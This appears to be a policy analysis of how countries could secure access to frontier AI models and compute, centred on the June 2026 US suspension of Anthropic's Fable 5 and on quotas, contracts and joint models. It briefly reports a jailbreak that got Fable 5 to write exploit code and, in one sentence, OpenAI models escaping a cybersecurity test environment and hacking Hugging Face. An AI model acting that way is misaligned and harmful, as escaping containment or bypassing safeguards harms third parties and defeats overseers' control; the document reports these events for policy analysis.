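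The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that their sales won't delay American orders. Neither measure was aimed at allies, but both show that giving American buyers priority has support in Washington.

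A promise of equal cuts also needs a penalty. If the country pays $3 per chip-hour and another customer offers $6, a developer that owes only a refund can earn an extra $720,000 a day by reselling the time on 10,000 chips. The penalty must exceed $3 per chip-hour, on top of the refund, to remove this incentive.

Licenses protect a country poorly in a compute shortage, because the developer can slow down the service for every user without revoking any licenses. With reserved capacity, the country can at least measure the shortfall. If the country owns and runs the chips itself, nobody abroad can reassign them, although the next shipment may arrive late. Leicht also suggests buying inference from several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centers. This helps if one site has a problem, but less if every provider is waiting for the same chips.

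### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two frontier models three days after their release. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreign national's access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
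| June 26 | The department lets selected American organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same.

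The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended access for Americans too. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available.

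The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the government had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

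Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The government had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

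Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model counts as an export, because the user gets an answer but doesn't see the weights or the code. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. But US rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's object code, the version that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

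An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the order ended a week later, after the company and the government negotiated. The order's weak legal basis therefore did little to help foreign users. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

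Allies were alarmed. The British MP Al Carns said British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada would be wrong not to diversify. The European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of talks and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

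French President Emmanuel Macron led the G7's June talks on access for "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026), but RUSI found that nothing conclusive came of them.

Anthropic settled the dispute with the US government. It trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, although the filter also stopped harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The allies that had lost access received no promise of compute.

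Foreign users got Fable 5 back at the same time as Americans, probably in part because Anthropic couldn't easily separate the two groups. Mythos 5 had a list of approved users, and American organizations got it back first. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. National license allocations would have the same weakness, because a list of each country's license holders would make it easy to cut off one country without affecting anyone else.

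Reserved capacity would have protected foreign users only a little better. A country with 10,000 chips reserved at Anthropic could have run Opus 4.8 on them, but not Fable 5. Chips inside the country would have kept running an open model. Neither licenses nor compute would have preserved access to the two frontier models, but compute would have left the country with more to fall back on.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

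Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and leading developers have voluntarily given it early access. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

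Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026), the request also reportedly covered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies released on September 22.

The Trump administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarized in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers could again share models with the institute before release.

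The US government apparently needed no formal order this time, unlike in June. According to RUSI, a request can be enough because early access for the US government can help a developer win public contracts, and a company in a dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse. Britain had no agreed allocation to enforce, because the institute's access was voluntary. A recipient that wants to test models itself would need that right in writing from both the developer and the US government.

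### Contracts and treaties

A contract can require a refund for days without service. For 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, the refund for an 18-day suspension would be about $13 million. That may be far less than the loss to a country whose hospitals and tax offices depend on the model. Under a guarantee of 99.9 percent availability, 18 days is as much downtime as the contract would allow in 49 years.

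Higher penalties would give the developer more reason to resist a government order to stop service, but contracts commonly excuse a company that stops because the law requires it. A country could ask for compensation even in that case. The developer would probably charge more for taking on that risk, since it can't control its government.

The developer could also promise to fight an order in court. Microsoft made such a promise to European customers in 2025, according to RUSI. The promise might help in a long suspension, but probably not in one that ends before a court can rule.

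A treaty would bind the US government directly. But trade treaties usually let governments break their rules to protect essential security interests, and the June order cited national security. An AI treaty would need narrower grounds for suspension, a notice period and an arbitrator who could award compensation. Even then, Congress could later pass a law that American courts would follow instead of the treaty, though the treaty would still make a suspension more embarrassing and expensive.

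In June, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that the government did not yet have the power it had just used against Anthropic. If Congress passed it, foreign users would lose one of their best legal arguments.

### Other suppliers and a fallback model

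Having several suppliers protects a country only if those suppliers don't all depend on the same government. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies on June 26, Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable, so for several days most foreign users could get neither developer's newest model. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the suspension of Fable 5, so the two restrictions were not entirely separate.

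A second supplier in another country would help more, but Leicht expects no country besides the United States and China to reach the frontier. For most US allies, the realistic backup is a somewhat weaker model. Leicht suggests that European countries jointly support a developer such as France's Mistral as this backup. They would have to use its models enough to keep it in business without forcing their own firms to accept worse AI in normal times.

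A country also needs enough chips to run its backup. Companies rushed to sign backup contracts for open models in June, according to Tom's Hardware, and a country that waited for the next suspension would have to compete with them. A country that normally used 100,000 chips abroad and had 10,000 at home could keep about a tenth of its capacity. It would have to decide in advance which hospitals, power companies and ministries would get that capacity first.

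Switching models takes preparation too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every internal tool that calls a restricted model and to check whether a replacement meets their data and testing rules. A ministry could practice by using its backup model for one day every few months. The law firm also advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals. Doing so is sensible for each company, but if many do it, the US government will find it easier to restrict only foreigners next time.

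### Local hosting and shared shutdown powers

Local hosting protects a country from a sudden cut-off only if its own staff control the machines and hold a copy of the frontier model's weights. An American company that runs a data center in Portugal still has to obey American orders. A developer is unlikely to give many countries a copy of the weights, because it can't recall a stolen one. Leicht recommends high-security local systems mainly for national security work.

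The two governments could instead share the power to shut a model down. No known agreement does this, but suppose the servers in Portugal needed a new digital key every 30 days to keep running the model. If both governments had to approve each key, either could stop the model by refusing. If either could issue a key alone, the United States couldn't stop it. If a neutral third party were added and any two of the three could issue a key, the United States would need the third party's support for a long suspension. Either government could still be allowed to stop the model for 72 hours in an emergency.

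Such a system would work only if the company running the servers didn't have to obey an American order to turn them off. The United States would also have to trust Portugal and the neutral party with a model that others might steal, and it would probably refuse to do so for a Mythos-class model.

### Data centers in exchange for access

Under Leicht's proposal to trade cheap energy for guaranteed access, the host country could threaten to cut the power if its access were withdrawn. Companies with data centers abroad would also lobby against a US order to break their promises.

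In June, the heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other technology firms talked with the administration about restoring the models, according to Tom's Hardware. But American customers had lost access too, and companies might lobby less if an order affected only Portugal.

The Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center in the United States about $543 million of roughly $10 billion in value, or a little over 5 percent. A country that could connect such a data center to power a year earlier than an American site could reasonably ask for part of that amount in guaranteed access. It couldn't expect the full amount, because the company would then gain nothing by coming. At $3 per chip-hour, the full $543 million would pay for 10,000 reserved chips for about two years.

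This estimate is only a rough guide, partly because building costs, taxes and political risks differ abroad. It also concerns a delay, whereas the threat in Leicht's proposal is to cut off a data center that is already running. If 100 megawatts powered 50,000 B200s that rented for $3 an hour, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue in a year without electricity. It might recover some of this by moving the chips.

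The host's leverage also changes over time. Before construction, the company can choose another country. Once the chips are installed, the host can threaten the company with a large loss, but the threat weakens as the chips age. The host could renew its leverage by supplying electricity to each new batch of chips only in return for a new access guarantee.

Cutting the power would hurt the host too. The data center might serve the host's own hospitals and firms, and customers in other countries would learn that its electricity supply depended on politics. Washington could respond by blocking new chips. The threat is therefore more believable as a response to a long and nearly complete loss of access than to a three-week suspension or a delayed model.

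Leicht acknowledges that investors would want compensation for the risk of losing power. A broader agreement between governments does not guarantee protection either. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which Leicht considers perhaps the closest existing arrangement to what importers need, has stalled.

### Why suppliers want to keep an off switch

A supplier government has good reasons to keep the power to withdraw access. Users may find a dangerous capability after release, thieves may break into a partner's systems, or a friendly government may lose power to a hostile one. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of a model's blocked abilities. The company disagreed with the June order but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by law.

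The rules could limit this power to serious cases. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

An agreement could allow immediate suspension only above a certain score. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would have scored low on the first question, because at least eight other models could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic was judging its own product. The US government and the recipient could each test the technique themselves, which is one reason early access for institutes like Britain's matters.

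A recipient may also get more compute by accepting an off switch. Suppose the United States offers either 5,000 chips that it can never withdraw or 10,000 that it can suspend. If it suspended the 10,000 for one month every year, they would still do as much work as about 9,200 chips running all year. The larger allocation is better for research and office work, which can wait a month. Because hospitals and power companies can't wait, the country would do best to ask for a small guaranteed allocation for them and accept the off switch on the rest.

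## When is an allocation better than open sale?

Under open sale, any buyer that passes the supplier's checks can buy as much as it wants at the market price. The supplier can refuse dangerous customers, but it doesn't decide how much each country gets. Open sale is better for most office work. An allocation is more likely to be worth its drawbacks where a shortfall would stop an essential service, or where a few extra users could do great damage. A country that needs a guarantee only for its hospitals and power companies could let everyone else buy on the open market.

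### Prices and quantities

A supplier government could limit foreign access by fixing the quantity, or it could fix a price, for example by adding a fee to each chip-hour sold abroad, and let buyers decide how much they want. The two methods would give the same result if the government knew exactly what access was worth to buyers and how much harm it caused. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which method is safer when the government lacks this information.

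If demand is higher than expected, a fixed price lets buyers take more than the government planned, while a fixed quantity leaves some buyers without access they would have paid well for. Fixing the quantity is therefore safer when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply, and fixing the price is safer when extra units do little additional harm and buyers lose a lot by going without them.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of fixing the price is:

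Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Weitzman derived the formula for a regulator and a producer, but it also fits limits on access. Here, C″ is the rate at which the value of one more chip falls as buyers get more chips. B″ is the negative of the rate at which the harm from one more chip rises, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about what access is worth. Setting a price works better than setting a quantity if the value of one more chip falls faster than the harm from it rises, and worse if the harm rises faster.

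Suppose a government plans for foreign buyers to use 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, but every chip-hour turns out to be worth $1 more to the buyers than the government expected. Each additional 50,000 chips lowers the value of the next chip-hour by $1. The table compares two invented cases that differ only in how fast harm rises as buyers use more chips.

| | Office assistant | Cyber-capable model |
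|---|---|---|
| Rise in harm per chip-hour for each extra 50,000 chips | $0.10 | $10 |
| Best increase in sales | 45,500 chips | 4,500 chips |
| Increase if the government fixed the price | 50,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
| Increase if it fixed the quantity | none | none |
| Loss per hour from fixing the price | $230 | $230,000 |
| Loss per hour from fixing the quantity | $23,000 | $2,300 |

A fixed quantity wastes 100 times as much as a fixed price for the office assistant, and the reverse is true for the cyber-capable model.

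Actual cyber risk may not follow such a smooth curve, because it depends mainly on who has the model. Suppose each organization with access has a 1 percent chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent with 10 organizations, 39 percent with 50, and 87 percent with 200, after which each additional organization adds little risk. A cap would therefore protect the supplier only if it were very low. Better security at each organization could do more. If it cut the individual risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak among 200 organizations would be 18 percent, less than half the chance among 50 organizations at 1 percent each.

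Weitzman also gives examples that support a guaranteed minimum. A government that needs a certain number of planes for a rescue should order that number. Offering a price would find the cheapest planes, but it might bring too few, which would be disastrous. A factory that runs short of a specialized ball bearing loses far more than the price of the bearing, because the machines and materials that depend on it stand idle. A hospital that has built its admissions system around a model would likewise lose far more than the price of access if it ran short.

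A factory that can buy any number of bearings elsewhere at a fixed price does not need a guaranteed quantity, because a shortfall costs it only that price. The same is true of a translation office that can switch to another model in an afternoon.

Chips complicate the comparison because factories can't make many more of them at short notice. Weitzman points out that when capacity is fixed, both methods produce about the same total. The choice then mainly affects who gets the chips. With a single price, they go to the buyers who will pay most, while separate quotas can leave one country short and another with more than it needs. This advantage of prices is larger when many countries' needs change independently, and smaller when they all rise at once, as they might during a worldwide cyberattack.

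### What quotas cost

Trade economists have studied quotas for decades, mostly on goods such as sugar, textiles and cars. The first cost of a quota is the extra profit that scarcity gives to whoever holds the right to import. Suppose a country's firms would rent 80,000 chips at $3 an hour, but a quota limits them to 50,000 and the rent rises to $4.50. Quota holders gain an extra $657 million a year without producing anything. Buyers also lose the use of 30,000 chips, which would have been worth about $197 million a year more than they cost.

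The extra profit can go to foreign sellers. When Japan limited its car exports to the United States in the 1980s, Japanese carmakers could charge more for each car they sold there and kept much of the gain. If a chip quota let Nvidia raise its prices in the country above, Nvidia, rather than the importers, could collect the $657 million.

These profits give companies a reason to lobby. A company that expects to earn $100 million from a share of the quota could rationally spend tens of millions on lawyers, lobbyists and political favors to get it. If five companies compete this way, they may together spend most of what the winner gains.

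Quotas also leave some entitlements idle and assign others to countries where they are worth less. If an extra chip-hour is worth $2 in one country and $6 in another, moving one chip from the first to the second for a year would create about $35,000 in value. Non-transferable quotas prevent this. Trading and auctions reduce some of these costs, as the table shows.

| Cost | If holders can trade | If the supplier auctions the quota |
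|---|---|---|
| Scarcity profits | Remain, and go to the first holders | Mostly go to the supplier government |
| Lobbying | Remains, because a quota is worth money even to a holder with no use for it | Shifts to the size of the quota and who may bid |
| Idle entitlements | Fall, because holders can sell | Fall, because bidders have to pay |
| Misallocation | Falls | Falls at first, but can return as needs change |
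| A total that is too low or too high | Remains | Remains, though the price shows how scarce access is |

Making allocations tradable isn't always an improvement. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when the goods they cover are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose the United States gives Lithuania ten licenses for a cyber-capable model to protect its power grid, and Lithuania sells them to German banks. Ten licenses are still in use, but none protects the Lithuanian grid. The supplier could allow trade in ordinary compute and forbid it for licenses with a specific security purpose.

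### The argument over the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have been the first large test of compute quotas, and critics expected it to drive countries away from American technology. CSIS thought the countries under caps would first try to join the top tier. Huawei couldn't quickly replace Nvidia, because its chips were at least one or two generations behind. CSIS worried more that several of these countries would gradually work together to build a less advanced set of AI tools that was good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. The rule also didn't control openly published weights. That gave countries a reason to build on open models, and Chinese developers published more of those than anyone else.

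The Biden administration argued that the rule would stop smuggling and raise security standards. Its fact sheet said that most chip orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were small enough to need no license. CSIS disputes another defense, that the caps would affect few countries because more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity was already in top-tier countries.

CSIS replied that the caps would badly hurt countries that were growing fast. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027. CSIS also distinguished telling a country that it will probably never lead in AI from forbidding it to try.

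Malaysia's case offers arguments for and against a national cap. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18 percent of the projected total, so American officials had reason to worry about who would use the chips. But a cap would have restricted a Malaysian bank as much as ByteDance. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets Chinese customers more precisely.

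The Bureau of Industry and Security said it dropped the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with second-tier countries. Almost any detailed quota would burden companies, but a supplier could avoid some of the diplomatic damage by negotiating amounts privately instead of publishing a ranking of countries.

Because the caps never took effect, nobody can measure how many countries they would have driven to other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer indirect evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its tokens in late 2024 and about 61 percent of those going to the top models in 2026. They suggest that American chip controls may have sped up this shift, but those controls targeted China, and the shift happened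 without any caps on the middle tier. OpenRouter's users can also change models easily, so they probably care more about price than most companies do. Still, the figures show that countries under a cap could now turn to Chinese models.

### Promoting exports instead

The Trump administration has tried to spread American AI by helping companies sell it. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which sets no national quotas. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data, models, security and applications.

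The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (February 2026) argues that open sale might need government help because many importers can't judge what AI will be worth to them, exporters struggle to coordinate and find financing, and companies prefer rich customers to strategically important ones. It recommends concentrating this help on treaty allies and on "swing states" in the Global South, countries that could choose either American or Chinese technology. The government would bring exporters together, use diplomacy to find buyers and settle their worries about sovereignty, and finance projects where capital is scarce.

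The Institute for Progress (IFP) made nine recommendations. Several of them would make the program more useful to small or cautious buyers:

- Count cloud services run by American companies as exports, because they are faster to deliver than new data centers.
- Offer packages in different sizes. A planned one-gigawatt data center in Kenya has reportedly stalled.
- Give buyers tools to test American models for themselves.
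- Measure how much of the exported capacity customers actually use.
- Give priority to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia over Europe and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong.

IFP also likes cloud services because they are "sticky" (customers keep paying and find it hard to leave) and because the provider can revoke access. A recipient country would see both features as risks.

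The government has limited money to influence where companies sell. IFP estimates that the government's two main financing agencies can provide about $305 billion over six years, or $51 billion a year, which must also cover transport, energy and other projects. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* adds that earlier financing of this kind made little difference to competition with China in telecom networks. It recommends including allied companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, which can fill gaps in what American firms sell.

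The program has started slowly. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in its rollout. Companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The IANS report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) says this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff to handle them.

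On November 16, the Commerce Department approved the first 33 packages under what it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of these packages, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Approved packages also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply for help with single deals without offering a complete package.

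These approvals let companies advertise with government support, but they aren't sales, and some of the sales that follow would probably have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue without it. The number of packages and the value of contracts don't show which sales happened because of the program. A better test is whether countries that American companies had neglected start using the technology.

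A package can make buying easier for a recipient, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum supply or create more chips. If the developer is already short of capacity, a successful sales campaign makes the queue longer.

### What could a country use instead?

An allocation is worth only what it adds to the country's next-best option, which for many uses is a model with openly published weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

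Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November, but it grew by a day every day because Kimi's score stayed the same. A country that relies on open models will therefore see the gap widen until the next release and then shrink suddenly. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may be closer to what a ministry would experience.

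Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the comparison leaves out models that aren't publicly available. A country would most need an allocation for those models, and without one it could be much more than three months behind the holders of a restricted model.

The case for an allocation also depends on price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scores close to it. Suppose the newest closed model would do work worth $1 billion a year in a country's offices and cost $300 million, for a net gain of $700 million. An open model that did work worth $900 million at half the price would bring a net gain of $750 million, so the offices would do better without the allocation. In network defense, where attackers might have the newest model, the open model might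 do work worth only $300 million, for a net gain of $150 million. Access to the newest model would then be worth up to $550 million more.

Better open models reduce the value of enterprise licenses, but they can raise the value of compute, because the weights are free to download but still need chips to run. A country that owns 10,000 chips gains whenever someone publishes a better open model. If it had 10,000 seats for a closed model instead, it would gain only a stronger bargaining position.

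Open models may not stay this close to the frontier. In their November 2025 proposal for a multinational model, Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough, and note that some licenses already restrict use. Meta's Llama license, for example, prohibits most military applications. A country can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but it can't make a foreign company publish the next version.

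### A jointly built model

Several countries, possibly including European countries, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, could build a frontier model together. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht thinks that these countries could afford it and that nothing else would fully protect them. Every other strategy depends on frontier models becoming cheap, open models keeping up, or the United States continuing to sell.

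Leicht thinks the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. If each performed like a B200, they would equal about 6.8 million H100s, or a third of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would each have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027, or together about a sixth of the number the project would need.

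Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures, projecting that in 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. These figures cover one training run and one cluster, while Leicht estimated the cost of a four-year program that could compete with the American developers. Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying at the frontier costs far more than building a single model. They expect to save money through better methods, as DeepSeek and Mistral did, though they acknowledge that those companies' models performed somewhat below the frontier.

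The June suspension of Anthropic's models strengthened the case for a joint project. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add an argument based on a July incident, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. However access is allocated, a country that buys it has no say in how developers train and test their models, whereas a member of a joint project would. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that this wouldn't automatically make the project safer.

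Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also describe distributed training, which could let data centers in several countries work on the same model without a single large site. But Europe will probably still have much less compute than the United States in 2030, and nobody has yet shown that the newest of these methods work at the scale of the largest models.

Leicht, one of the plan's advocates and also its most detailed critic, expects it probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. Although the project is meant to end dependence on the United States, its builders would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence.

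As insurance, the project would cost $125 billion a year. If its members estimated a 10 percent chance each year of losing American models for the whole year, the project would be worth that cost only if the loss would cost them more than $1.25 trillion, assuming the joint model worked well enough to replace the American ones. Sales of the model could lower the cost, but its builders would still have to find chips to run it and decide how much of that capacity each member could use.
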